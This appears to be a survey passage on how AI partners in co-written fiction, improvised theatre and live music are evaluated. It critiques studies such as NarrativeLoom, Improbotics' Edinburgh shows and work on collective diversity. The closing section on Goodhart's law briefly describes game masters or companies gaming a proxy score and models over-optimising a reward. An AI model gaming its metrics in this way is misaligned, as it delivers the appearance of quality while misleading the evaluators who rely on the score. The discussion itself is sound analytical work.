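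Detecting a small preference between two models takes many votes. If voters prefer one model 59% of the time, an evaluator needs about 250 votes on that pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Repeated votes from the same person, or on the same dialogue, add less information than votes from new people or on new dialogues. It also helps to check whether a trivial feature, such as reply length, predicts the votes as well as the model judge does.

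An evaluator who finds disagreement should report it and say who the voters were. For example, if 70% of readers prefer model A but 60% of the people who played with both models prefer B, averaging the two groups puts A ahead with 55%. That would mislead a developer who wants a model people enjoy playing with.

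## Co-authored fiction judged as a story and as joint writing

When people write stories with an AI agent, evaluators can judge the finished story, the writer's experience of writing it, or how much stories differ across writers. Good results on the first two don't guarantee variety, since many writers may each enjoy writing a good story with a model that gives them all the same plot.

Evaluations of tools for creative work most often measure the user's experience. Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025), in *Beyond Productivity*, reviewed 173 of these evaluations, published between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 155 measured the user's experience, 93 measured the quality of what the user made and only ten measured the diversity of ideas across a collection. Twenty-six looked for benefits to the user, such as learning or well-being. The tools include drawing and music software as well as writing assistants,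 so the proportions for fiction may differ.

In many of the evaluations, the researchers wrote their own questions, and Cox and colleagues found no validated measure of whether users felt the work was theirs. Even a measure as simple as session length was ambiguous, because some researchers treated a short session as efficient while others treated a long one as a sign that the user was engaged.

### Panels of judges and Torrance scores

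The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed a common method for judging finished work, the consensual assessment technique. People who know the field independently rate a set of works for creativity, using their own sense of the word. The researchers then check that the judges broadly agree and average their ratings. The method suits an activity whose rules don't define success because it doesn't require a theory of what makes a story creative, though the score depends on who the judges are.

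Torrance scores split the judgment into four parts. The psychologist E. Paul Torrance designed tests in which people produce many ideas, and researchers score them for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds), originality (how rare) and elaboration (how detailed). The Torrance Test for Creative Writing keeps the four names but replaces the counts with 14 pass-or-fail questions for experts. For example, under fluency, the expert decides whether the ending feels earned. A high fluency score can therefore mean many ideas in one study and good pacing in another.

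Experts often disagree on these questions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for coherence, about 0.4 for originality and 0.66 for theme. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people rated 100 pieces of writing, and their agreement on a similar scale was 0.23 for craft and only 0.04 for originality.

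Adding judges helps if they disagree at random. If any two judges' ratings correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging the scores of four judges gives a reliability of 0.73 if a single judge's reliability is r = 0.4, but even 20 judges reach only 0.45 if it is 0.04. Adding judges also doesn't resolve differences of taste, such as those between role-play voters who want different kinds of scene.

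*Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) warns that nobody has yet validated tests of human creativity for use on AI models. This matters most when researchers use the scores to rank models by general creativity. It matters less when a panel judges only a particular story, which it can do regardless of who wrote it.

### What the Creativity Support Index asks

The most popular specialised questionnaire for measuring the writer's experience is the Creativity Support Index, which 50 of the 173 evaluations used in whole or in part. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Interaction via Usability, User Experience and Acceptance Measures for MMM-C* (2025), it has twelve statements, two for each of six factors: enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort.

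In the full version, the user also compares the factors two at a time and picks the more important one, which makes 15 choices. The index is

(1/3) × Σ (factor score × number of times the user chose that factor).

Each factor score has a maximum of 20, so the index has a maximum of 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. If a writer never chooses immersion, it doesn't count toward their score. Writers therefore set their own standard, which is useful when the activity has none, but two writers who both give a tool 70 may be praising different things.

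The index was made for software tools, and its collaboration factor covers working with other people. The MMM-C study, which tested a music program, left that factor out. A newer version, described in *AI Drawing Partner* (2025), adds communication, alignment, agency and partnership with the AI, but Cox and colleagues found only two evaluations that used it. Most scores on the index are therefore weak evidence of whether the AI was a good co-author.

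*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured both the writers' experience and the quality of their work. Sixteen people each wrote story outlines with two systems, both using GPT-4o. One was an ordinary chat that the writer led. In the other, the AI planned the work and asked the writer for ideas and judgments along the way. The AI-led system scored 75.5 on the index, compared with 52.8 for the chat. Twenty outside raters also preferred its outlines, which had an average win rate of 61%, compared with 37% for the chat's.

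This result complicates a conclusion of *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025). The review covered 62 studies of co-creative systems and found that people with more control were more satisfied and felt more ownership of the work. The writers in Tang and colleagues' experiment gave up control of the process and still rated it higher, perhaps because managing a chatbot is tedious. However, each session lasted only 15 minutes, and some participants felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, which they might mind more when writing a novel than an outline.

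### NarrativeLoom, rated by writers and by experts

Writers and experts can also judge the same system quite differently. *NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Zha and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing system with ten AI personas, such as a mystery writer and a comedian. Each persona proposes the next story beat, a short plan of the setting, characters and events. The writer picks one and can edit it. The system then expands it into 800 to 1,000 words.

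Fifty people used NarrativeLoom and an ordinary chatbot built on the same model for 20 minutes each, starting from the same idea. They rated both on six questions adapted from the Creativity Support Index and another questionnaire. Four professional writers then judged 20 pairs of the finished stories without knowing which system had produced them, and two of the writers read each pair.

| Measure | NarrativeLoom | Chatbot |
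|---|---|---|
| Writers: diversity of story possibilities (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| Writers: novelty | 4.20 | 3.94 |
| Writers: coherence | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Writers: fit with their own wishes | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| Writers: engagement | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Writers: usability | 4.42 | 4.36 |
| Experts: Torrance tests passed (of 14) | 9.72 | 5.00 |
| Experts: originality tests passed (of 3) | 1.07 | 0.38 |

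The experts preferred the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 comparisons, but the writers saw little difference between the systems. Only their diversity ratings differed significantly (p = 0.037), and that result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six questions. According to the paper's abstract, users found the stories more novel, but that difference was not significant.

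Writers and experts may disagree because the writers rated the experience of using each system, while the experts saw only the text. The NarrativeLoom stories were also twice as long as the chatbot's, about 3,800 words compared with 1,900, largely because NarrativeLoom turns every beat into a long passage. A longer story has more room for scenes and rounded characters, which the Torrance questions reward, and the experts complained that the chatbot's stories read like summaries. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ten personas from the effect of length. A chatbot that expanded its stories to 3,800 words would be a fairer comparison.

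The choice of participants may also have favoured NarrativeLoom. Ma and colleagues excluded 44 of the 94 people who had passed the opening test, because they had spent too little time on the systems or finished fewer than two beats in NarrativeLoom. The rule about beats applied only to NarrativeLoom, so it could remove people who gave up on that system but not people who gave up on the chatbot.

Ma and colleagues conclude that novices benefited more than experienced writers. This is plausible, since people with fewer ideas of their own would value ten suggestions more, but the evidence is weak. Novices rated NarrativeLoom higher than the chatbot for novelty (4.26 against 3.78), while experienced writers rated the two about the same (3.94 and 4.00) and found the chatbot easier to use (4.67 against 4.39). However, the difference between the groups was not significant, and experts preferred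 the NarrativeLoom stories about as strongly for both groups.

All these results compare one AI partner with another. Nobody wrote a full story alone, so the study can't show how much either system added to what the writers could have done without it.

### A winning pair with no person in it

If a collaboration were judged only by its product, removing the person might be the best way to improve it. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 pairs of people with pairs of GPT-4 agents and with a single GPT-4 agent. The tasks were to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive office parties and find ways for society to save water. Three trained judges used Amabile's technique to rate the 1,212 proposals, each 50 to 100 words long, for creativity, novelty and usefulness.

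In one type of AI pair, the first agent proposed an idea and the second criticised it. In the other type, both agents did both jobs. Both types beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. Results for usefulness were mixed. In the cafeteria task, for example, AI pairs with separate roles beat the human pairs, but those with identical roles did not.

It is less clear that the AI pairs won because they collaborated. They revised each idea until one agent gave it 10 out of 10 for creativity, which took about four exchanges, while the single agent wrote only one draft. The pairs did better than the single agent on creativity in two of the three tasks, but a single agent that criticised and revised its own draft four times might have done just as well. The human pairs could work however they liked, and nobody told them to continue until an idea scored 10.

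The experiment also can't show what an AI adds to a person's work, because no person worked with an AI in any condition. Luan and colleagues suggest that politeness and the effort of coordinating held the human pairs back, but no person wrote alone, so they can't tell whether the pairs did worse than their members would have done separately.

This matters little to someone who needs an idea for the cafeteria, because the better proposal is better whoever wrote it. It matters more in co-authored fiction when the writer wants the experience of writing, because nobody had the experience of making the winning proposals. Luan and colleagues also caution that storytelling may depend more on emotional experience than their tasks did.

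### Influence from turn to turn

Panels and questionnaires usually give one score to a whole story or session, so they don't show who steered it. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, tracked influence turn by turn in stories that visitors to a Danish science museum wrote with GPT-4o. A visitor or group typed a passage, the model continued it briefly, and they repeated this until the visitor left. Someone else then took over the story. Over nine days, 768 sessions produced 27 stories with 3,230 exchanges.

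The first measure, alignment, is whether one side follows the other's emotional tone. Fundal and colleagues turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the passage's tone by how close its embedding was to those of positive and negative words. Then they correlated the tone of each visitor passage with that of the model's reply, and the tone of each model passage with that of the next visitor passage. Only the model followed the other side's tone.

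Exploration measures how far a story moves in meaning. Fundal and colleagues grouped consecutive visitor passages, averaged the embeddings in each group and measured the distances between the averages, then repeated this with larger and larger groups. As the groups grow, the averages soon become similar if the story keeps returning to the same castle and dragon, but stay further apart if it moves from the castle to a space station.

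Novelty is how surprising a passage is to a language model that has read the preceding 128 tokens (words or parts of words):

novelty = average of −log₂ p(token).

A token that the model gave a one-in-eight chance adds 3 bits of surprise. Transience is the same calculation for the 128 tokens after the passage, with only the passage as context. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when a passage is surprising but makes the text after it easy to predict.

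Visitors wrote more surprising passages than GPT-4o did. Fundal and colleagues also conclude that the visitors' new ideas influenced the story more, because resonance rose by 0.97 bits for each extra bit of novelty in visitors' passages and by 0.84 bits in GPT-4o's. This doesn't follow, because resonance is novelty minus transience, so it would rise by exactly 1 bit per bit even if novelty had no relation to what came next. A slope of 0.97 means that transience hardly changed with novelty, so surprising passages lasted about as well as ordinary ones. Visitors' passages also had higher transience on average, which suggests that they influenced the story less, although short passages may give the language model less to predict from.

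To find out what the visitors added, Fundal and colleagues generated a matching set of stories in which a second language model took the visitors' place. Each simulated visitor had the same number of turns as a real one and was given only the last exchange when it took over. The matched stories therefore control for turn-taking, handovers, session length and the storytelling model's habits. The real visitors explored more widely than the simulated ones.

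This is a replacement comparison like those in Overcooked, and it replaces hundreds of different people with one model. Some of the extra exploration may come from the number of people, and a single visitor who wrote all day might have stayed closer to the castle. A simulation with many different models or personas would be a stricter test. The comparison also included no stories by two people, so nobody knows whether the visitors would have explored more or less with a human partner.

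### When a deleted suggestion changes the plot

Some researchers treat uptake, the survival of a suggestion in the later text, as a sign that it was useful. Cox and colleagues describe evaluations that measure how similar the final work is to the tool's suggestions. Similarity is easy to calculate but can miss a contribution.

Suppose a writer is writing a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from her dead brother. The AI suggests that the brother faked his death. The writer finds this corny and deletes it, but it makes her wonder who else could have sent the letters, and she decides that the keeper has been writing them herself. None of the suggestion stays in the story, so its uptake is zero, even though it changed the plot. The AI also writes three paragraphs about a storm. The writer keeps them all, so they get full credit, although she would have put a storm there anyway.

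Uptake also depends on the other participant. A model that continues whatever it receives will take up a visitor's worst ideas along with the best, while a demanding writer may reject nearly everything a good AI offers. Comparing uptake in these two cases would make the visitor look like a better contributor than the AI.

Evaluators can do better by tracking story elements rather than words. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along chains of contributors. One contributor planned the story, the next wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. A language model then labelled what each contributor did with every character and event. In all-human chains, 14% of these actions dropped an element and 8% transformed one. In all-AI chains, 44% only paraphrased an element.

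In one human chain, the first draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next writer turned the scene into an AI waking to its first experience, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7. A comparison of wording might give the first writer little credit, but the labels can show that the scene survived in another form. The faked death would still be labeled as dropped, even if it prompted later ideas.

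Withholding suggestions from randomly chosen writers would show only the suggestions' average effect. To learn what the idea of the faked death changed, the evaluator can ask the writer, right after she deletes it, what she is thinking of doing next, though people don't always know where their ideas come from.

### Better stories that resemble one another

A writer who likes a suggestion cannot tell whether many other writers got the same one, so evaluators can detect this repetition only by comparing stories across a collection. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of stories written from the same prompt. Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but the all-AI stories were much less diverse (0.19 against 0.53). Two separate AI chains both produced a researcher who treats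 a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as more writers use the same AI. Participants wrote stories of three to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Some worked alone, and others shared the work with an AI in different ways. For each arrangement, the researchers collected about 50 stories for each of four sets of words, and other people rated them for usability and creativity.

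They define the diversity of a collection as the average of 1 − k(o, o′) over pairs of stories, where k measures how similar the two are. Identical stories add 0 and very different ones add nearly 1. If a share x of writers use the AI, the diversity of all the stories is

(1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA,

where D_H is the diversity of stories by people working alone, D_A is that of stories written with the AI, and D_HA is the average difference between a story of one kind and a story of the other.

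Suppose, for illustration, that D_H = 0.6, D_A = 0.3 and D_HA = 0.6. If nobody uses the AI, diversity is 0.6. It falls only to 0.525 when half the writers use the AI, but to 0.3 when all of them do. Three quarters of the loss occurs as the second half of the writers start using it, so a study of early users could underestimate the loss.

The results mostly support the concern that a partner can help individual writers while making their stories less diverse as a group. With a single model, average quality generally rose as more people used it, and diversity generally fell. Both changes were largest when people just copied the model's story, which involves little collaboration. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text, diversity was only slightly below that of people working alone. It was lower when the roles were reversed.

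The loss of diversity also depends on the AI's design. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the single model with a mixture of five models that wrote from the viewpoints of many personas. As a share of the diversity that people reached alone, the gain was 46% for copied stories, 18% when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote, and 8% when the AI supplied the ideas and people wrote.

The stories were very short, and most had only one rater. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated the spread of the AI by mixing stories from separate groups. When they let people choose whether to use the AI, diversity was close to what the mixtures predicted, but they tested this only on a task of inventing scientific hypotheses. They measured how long people took but not whether people enjoyed writing, so "help" here means a higher average rating and, in some arrangements, less time.

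To find where a person could restore the missing variety, Li and colleagues put people into one role in otherwise all-AI chains. When people planned the stories, diversity rose without lowering creativity ratings, and the effect lasted through the later AI stages. Diversity also rose when people revised the stories, but creativity ratings fell. Having people write or review the draft made much less difference.

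To choose between the roles, Li and colleagues put creativity, diversity and the contributors' enjoyment on a common scale and combined them:

U = u × diversity + v × creativity + (1 − u − v) × enjoyment.

They then calculated which role was best for each choice of the weights u and v. Planning offered the best balance overall, although an evaluator still has to choose the weights.

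## Improvised theatre with AI performers

Improvisers make up a scene as they perform it, usually from an audience suggestion. A performer can't take back a line the audience has heard, whereas a novelist working with an AI can delete its bad suggestions. The other performers have to respond to the line, so its effect depends partly on them.

### Offers and what partners make of them

Anything a performer says or does on stage is an offer. Partners accept an offer by treating it as true in the scene, and under the principle of "yes, and" they also build on it. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a paper on chatbots' habit of affirming their users, says this habit only partly resembles "yes, and". ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could accept a remark by repeating its keywords, but it added very little.

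Justifying an offer means finding a reason why it fits what the scene has already established. According to *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson, 2021), an improviser can't say anything wrong, and people ultimately judge a scene by how well its surprises fit back into the story.

Suppose a woman takes her dog to a vet, and the actor playing the vet gets his lines from a language model. She says, "He hasn't eaten since Sunday." The vet answers, "The ferry leaves at nine." She turns to the dog and says, "So you were going to leave without telling me." The vet says, "He asked me to keep it quiet." The scene is now about a dog running away from home with the vet's help. If she had replied, "No, I asked about his food," the line about the ferry would have been a mistake that stopped the scene.

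A judge who scored the ferry line for relevance would give it the same low mark in both versions, but a judge who scored its effect would also be scoring the woman's skill, because the effect depends on her reply.

Improvisers can use even a plain error as material. In a 2021 show by the theatre company Improbotics, the operator of an AI narrator typed "Sally" when the heroine's name was Sandra. A male actor came on as Sally, the cast got a joke out of it, and they soon dropped the character. A program that checks stories for contradicted facts would have counted the wrong name only as an error.

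Offers also include tone, facial expression and body language. In *Improv and AI*, Hines describes an exercise in which actors must rely on these to convey the scene, because they may only say numbers in order. A transcript would be the same whether they had played a quarrel or a marriage proposal.

### Guessing who is the machine

The first experiments asked the audience a question with a correct answer instead of scoring lines of dialogue. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by how it converses. Mathewson and Mirowski staged a version with A.L.Ex, a chatbot they had trained on film subtitles, which could speak through a small robot (*Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test*, 2017).

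In one game, Mathewson and Mirowski explained the test to the audience and performed two scenes, one with the chatbot and one with a hidden person supplying the robot's lines. Nearly everyone in the audience identified the AI. In another game, they performed only the scene with the hidden person and then asked whether the audience suspected anything. About half believed that an AI had performed flawlessly. Since no AI was involved, that belief came from what the performers had told them. Mathewson and Mirowski call the observations from both games anecdotal.

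*Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) extended the guessing to a whole cast wearing headphones. A "Cyborg" spoke lines from the chatbot, a "Puppet" spoke lines that a hidden improviser typed, and "free-will humans" made up their own. At the end, the audience voted on which performer had which role.

Attentive spectators could easily spot the Cyborg. The chatbot's median response time was over two seconds, while people in conversation often leave gaps of only 0.2 seconds, and typing errors such as "dessert" for "desert" also gave performers away. But the actors could bluff, and in two of six London shows some spectators mistook a free-will human for a Cyborg. Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025), in *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, report that comedians later invented ways to "sound like an AI", and the researchers see this as showing the test's limits.

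The vote measures how well spectators can tell whether a line came from a human or an AI. An actor who imitates a robot convincingly may fool them and still be an excellent partner. A chatbot could also pass as human by giving short, quick answers that leave its partners to invent everything.

The performers' comments in 2018 were more informative about partnership. They said working with the system took more effort than working with a human partner, and that it rarely brought back characters or plot items. One compared it to "a very new improvisor with strange impulses". Others said it forced them to listen more. Mathewson and Mirowski count even the comparison with a beginner as positive, because they want a system that challenges good improvisers.

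Comparing Cyborgs with Puppets could have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the earpiece, which handicaps an actor even when a person writes the lines. But Mathewson and Mirowski didn't report the questionnaire answers by role, citing the collaborative nature of improvisation.

### From character to narrator

In the 2021 show, Branch and colleagues dropped the guessing and used GPT-3 as a narrator. An operator typed a running summary of the scene and chose which of the model's continuations to read aloud through an animated robot on a screen. During one 12-minute scene, GPT-3 produced 455 sentences, and the operator used only some of them.

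All five performers were satisfied with how the AI moved the story forward, yet three slightly agreed that it mainly introduced absurd or random information. One explained how both could be true, saying they enjoyed having to justify the change when the narrator announced that their sad character was happy. Such contradictions can make an AI character seem broken, but they can do less harm when the AI is the narrator, because they give the actors a change of mood to play.

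Six of the nine audience members who responded were satisfied with the narration. Nine people can't represent an audience, especially as seven of them said they came mainly because of the AI.

### A month at the Edinburgh Fringe

The largest of these studies is *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024). Improbotics gave 26 shows at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, with 20 improvisers and more than 1,750 spectators in total.

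A microphone at the front of the stage picked up the dialogue, and software turned it into text. An operator typed in what the software missed, such as who was speaking. Three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) continuously generated replies, which the operator could make "more snarky" or "more punny" by pressing buttons. A second performer, the curator, read the replies on a tablet and picked one, which a computer voice spoke into the Cyborg's earpiece. In some games, a small robot spoke the reply instead.

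In one scene, the Cyborg was dating Paul and met his parents. The audience had suggested "ketchup soup", and the Cyborg called the soup comforting and later said, "I can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from". The line fits the scene, but some of the company worried about such sensible replies. Much of the comedy with earlier chatbots had come from watching actors make sense of nonsense, and sensible replies seemed to take that away.

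The researchers collected 150 survey responses from spectators and 21 from actors. Around 100 spectators scored the AI as a performer:

| How the AI appeared to spectators | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Communicating naturally | 33 |
| Having a mind of its own | 45 |
| Similar to a human actor | 53 |
| Machine-like | 64 |
| Motivated toward mutual benefit with the other actors | 64 |
| Ignorant of the scenes | 76 |

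Spectators were also asked how the show had changed their view of AI. 37% said they were more excited about using AI tools for creativity, and only 16% said they were more optimistic about robots as storytellers. Branch and colleagues write that a majority were more excited about AI as a creative partner, but 37% is not a majority. Each person could pick only one answer, so nobody could report both changes.

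The actors answered mostly open-ended questions and reported widely varying experiences. One wrote that the AI's responses often elevated the scene, and another that it "pushed me to take more risks". Others described long scenes as "a bit of a slog" or compared them to improvising with a five-year-old. Several mentioned delays, and two complained that the AI made "yes, and" difficult or didn't fully do it.

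Spectators and actors saw the robots' weak lines differently. Spectators said they mostly watched the improvisers work around the robots' limitations, and many enjoyed it. This meant extra work for the actors, one of whom noted that the audience loved seeing them struggle with absurd lines but that the cast had to steer the plot more as a result. The spectators' fairly high score for mutual benefit also contrasts with the actors' complaints about "yes, and". But the groups answered different questions, so nobody can calculate the size of the gap.

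Spectators also couldn't see everything that went wrong. One actor who played the Cyborg knew what information a long scene needed to end, but the AI never supplied it. The actor felt "frustrated and helpless", because the format didn't allow the Cyborg's actor to improvise the missing line. To measure what the AI contributed, an evaluator should compare the scene with one in which the same actor speaks freely. The Edinburgh study had no such comparison, so it can't show whether the AI made the scenes better or worse.

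Even people who watched the same show credited different performers. One actor thought the AI's lines in a scene were good but that the performance made them excellent. A reviewer quoted by Branch and colleagues wrote that almost all the laughs came from the AI robot rather than the human cast.

### Whose contribution an operator's choice measures

When a curator picks the lines, the audience judges the model and the curator together. If one generated line in ten would help a scene, an actor who had to say whichever line came first would get a helpful one 10% of the time. A curator who saw ten independent lines from the same model and always recognised a good one would find at least one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

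Real curators do worse than this. In Edinburgh, they had to follow the scene while reading a stream of lines that arrived late, and they didn't always choose the most appropriate one. A curator can also damage a good line. One kept pressing the button too early, so the robot cut the other actors off.

After adjusting for the number of lines each model produced, Branch and colleagues found that lines from all three models had a similar chance of being selected. This is a reasonable comparison of the models because the curators didn't know which one had written each line. But selection doesn't show what a line did for the scene, just as the survival of a suggestion in a written story doesn't show what it did for the story.

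A theatre company could separate these contributions by keeping the actor and the earpiece the same while varying who writes the candidate lines (a model or a hidden improviser) and how one is chosen (by a curator or at random). Comparing the two writers under the same curator would show what the model adds or takes away relative to a person. Comparing the curator with random choice would show how much the choosing matters. The Improbotics studies didn't make these comparisons, and a paying audience might dislike the randomly chosen lines.

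Mirowski and colleagues describe how, in 2024, Improbotics replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses, and the Cyborg chose among the lines while trying to keep eye contact with the other actors. The contributions are now harder to separate because the same person selects, times and performs each line.

### Stages and concerts in 2025 and 2026

Improbotics still uses a human operator, even with more capable models. In Reuters' *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026), Mirowski says that "for us, adding AI means adding a human" and describes a new show with a cast of 11 and a full-time person to run the AI.

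Other performers give the AI a more prominent part. In *Garrett Millerick*, Richardson (2026) reviewed a Fringe show in which the comedian Millerick competes with an AI version of himself that improvises on suggestions from the audience's phones. Richardson found the AI funnier than many human comics at the festival but thought Millerick won narrowly. This is one critic's opinion of one show, and stand-up tests a different skill from scene work because the comedian has no partner whose offers he must accept.

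Researchers can also stage improvised drama without human actors. In *HAMLET* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AI actors improvise from an outline and handle props such as letters and weapons, and a specialised judge model scores the result. This makes performances easy to repeat, but the score doesn't measure whether a human actor would want to perform with the AI actors.

Improvised music raises the same questions but leaves less room for delay. An actor can fill a two-second wait with a look or a gesture, but two seconds is a whole bar at 120 beats per minute. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026) notes that some of Google's live music models work in two-second chunks, so a player's input takes at least that long to affect the sound. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 systems and found that 85% had designs that addressed delay.

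In music, developers do have something to measure. In *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2025) trained an AI accompanist by rewarding chords that fit the melody in harmony and timing. But a soloist can build on a clashing chord, much as the woman did with the ferry, and a reward for fit would penalize that chord.

*CrowdForge* (Hopkins, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that performers and audience could experience the same concert very differently. In two concerts with 19 audience members in total, people voted by phone on settings such as genre, tempo and guitar sound. A model generated clips from the votes, a DJ chose and arranged them, and a guitarist improvised along. When audience members could influence the music, they rated their sense of control above the neutral point of the scale, and some picked extreme settings just to hear their own influence.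 The guitarist, however, said, "All the agency is taken away from me". The guitarist also called moments when the music came together "magical" and valued being pushed into combinations they would never have considered.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people's sense of agency depends mainly on whether they can observe their influence. The interviews support this, but the concerts didn't directly vary whether people could observe it. The 14 people who completed the questionnaire gave similar agency ratings whether they controlled the sound, the visuals or both (p = 0.721).

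A single concert may also be too short to judge a partner. Gunawan (2026) examines a duo who played AI instruments over five performances, and argues in *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* that mutual agency comes from the performers' practice rather than the instrument's design.

### Who watches, who answers and who rescues the scene

Only about 9% of the Edinburgh spectators returned a survey, and more of them came out of curiosity about robots and AI than out of love for improvised comedy. People who dislike AI probably stayed away. Branch and colleagues present the results for discussion rather than as statistical claims.

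The actors' 21 survey responses were anonymous, so several may have come from the same actor after different shows. The people who built the system also belonged to the company and ran the survey, which could have made the actors' answers more favourable, although some of the actors' comments were blunt.

Novelty may have raised the ratings too. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that audiences at earlier robot shows were judging the novelty of the premise as well as the comedy. In August 2026, Mirowski told Reuters that he felt the novelty was wearing off and "tiredness was settling in". An audience today might rate the 2023 show lower, even with the same lines.

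Human skill is the hardest influence to remove. As Mathewson and Mirowski wrote in 2017, the best improvisers can make any scene partner look talented, so a successful scene with experts is weak evidence of the AI's ability. Similarly, people in Overcooked could score well with an agent that never changed its route because they planned around it. Evaluators could pair the same AI with experts and beginners. If the scenes worked only with the experts, the experts would probably be responsible for much of the AI's success.

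## How a hidden success metric enters an evaluation

Fiction, role-play and improvised theatre have no win condition, but an evaluation can give them one by accident. Evaluators need a score, so they choose a proxy. The proxy becomes a hidden success metric when somebody treats a higher score as the aim, even though nobody said the activity had one. This can happen at five points.

| Where the goal enters | Example | How it works as a win condition |
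|---|---|---|
| The task | NCP-Bench requires the player to reach goals taken from a film's plot. | A game master (GM) fails if it follows the players to a different ending. |
| The checklist | D20 Bench fails a GM that sets a target number of 12, because its code accepts only certain numbers. | Evaluators list what they can check, and good decisions that aren't on the list earn nothing. |
| The raters | Voters in RP-Bench choose between single replies. | A reply that impresses immediately wins, even if its style becomes tiresome over a long scene. |
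| The participants | Siu and colleagues paid Hanabi players for each point of their average score. | Players want points, so they value partners who help them get points. |
| Training | Li, Ng and colleagues trained Diplomacy negotiators on messages from players who were gaining territory. | Training makes whatever went with success more common, whether or not it made someone a good partner. |

An outsider can find a scripted ending or a checklist by reading the scoring rules. Goals that enter through raters or pay are harder to spot because nobody tells voters to prefer instant appeal. Training can do the most damage because it strengthens a goal that entered somewhere else. A leaderboard that ranks GMs by scripted endings may lead some groups to choose the wrong GM, but training a GM on the same score changes how it behaves with every group.

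A count can become the measure of success even when the task is about open-endedness. In AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, AI agents had to design such a benchmark and test themselves on it. According to the page's summary, which was written by a language model and carries a warning that it may contain errors, one agent had completed 30 benchmarks by day 122 and 50 by day 128, but these totals don't measure the quality of the work.

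### Goodhart's law at the game table

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Suppose a game master's score is the number of player ideas it takes up in a session. Among ordinary game masters, a higher count probably goes with better sessions.

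A developer who tests many GMs and picks the one with the highest count will probably get a good GM, but one that also happened to have talkative players. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for the errors in it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as

M = G + noise,

where G is the quality the evaluator cares about. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally, a GM that scores 10 points above average is likely to be only about 5 points better than average. It is still the developer's best choice, but it will tend to disappoint. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

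A GM can push the count of accepted ideas far beyond its normal range by accepting everything the players propose. One player announces that he owns the captain's castle, another that she is the captain's mother, and soon there is no plot left. In this example of extremal Goodhart, the count's link with quality may hold for sessions with five or fifteen accepted ideas but break down at sixty.

In causal Goodhart, the developer raises the score without improving what made it a useful sign of quality. GMs that listen well take up many player ideas and also run good sessions. Ordering a GM to mention a player's idea in every reply raises the number of ideas taken up but doesn't make the GM listen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, rewarding length may produce longer answers that are no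 better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aim differs from the evaluator's. A company that knows reviewers use this count could add a companion character who keeps asking the players for tiny suggestions, all of which the GM accepts. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

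Testing each GM in more sessions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a GM that accepts everything or a company that games the count. The size of rare errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if huge errors are common enough compared with exceptional quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. For example, a GM that got stuck repeating players' lines might register 500 accepted ideas and come first. Evaluators should therefore read the highest-scoring sessions before trusting the ranking.

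### When players adopt the score as their aim

A score can also change what participants want. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached the daily step goal on their Fitbits. Value capture happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own situation.

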